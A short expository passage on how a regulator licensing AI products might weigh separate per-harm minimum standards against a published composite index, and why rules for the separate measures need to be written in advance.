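A regulator deciding whether to license an AI product has good reason to measure each grave harm separately and set a minimum standard for each. An index is better suited to comparing the products that meet those standards, or to tracking the whole industry over time, provided the regulator publishes the index's components. Separate measures still need a rule written in advance, because otherwise a regulator under pressure to approve a popular product can decide afterwards that any measure the product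 failed was unimportant.
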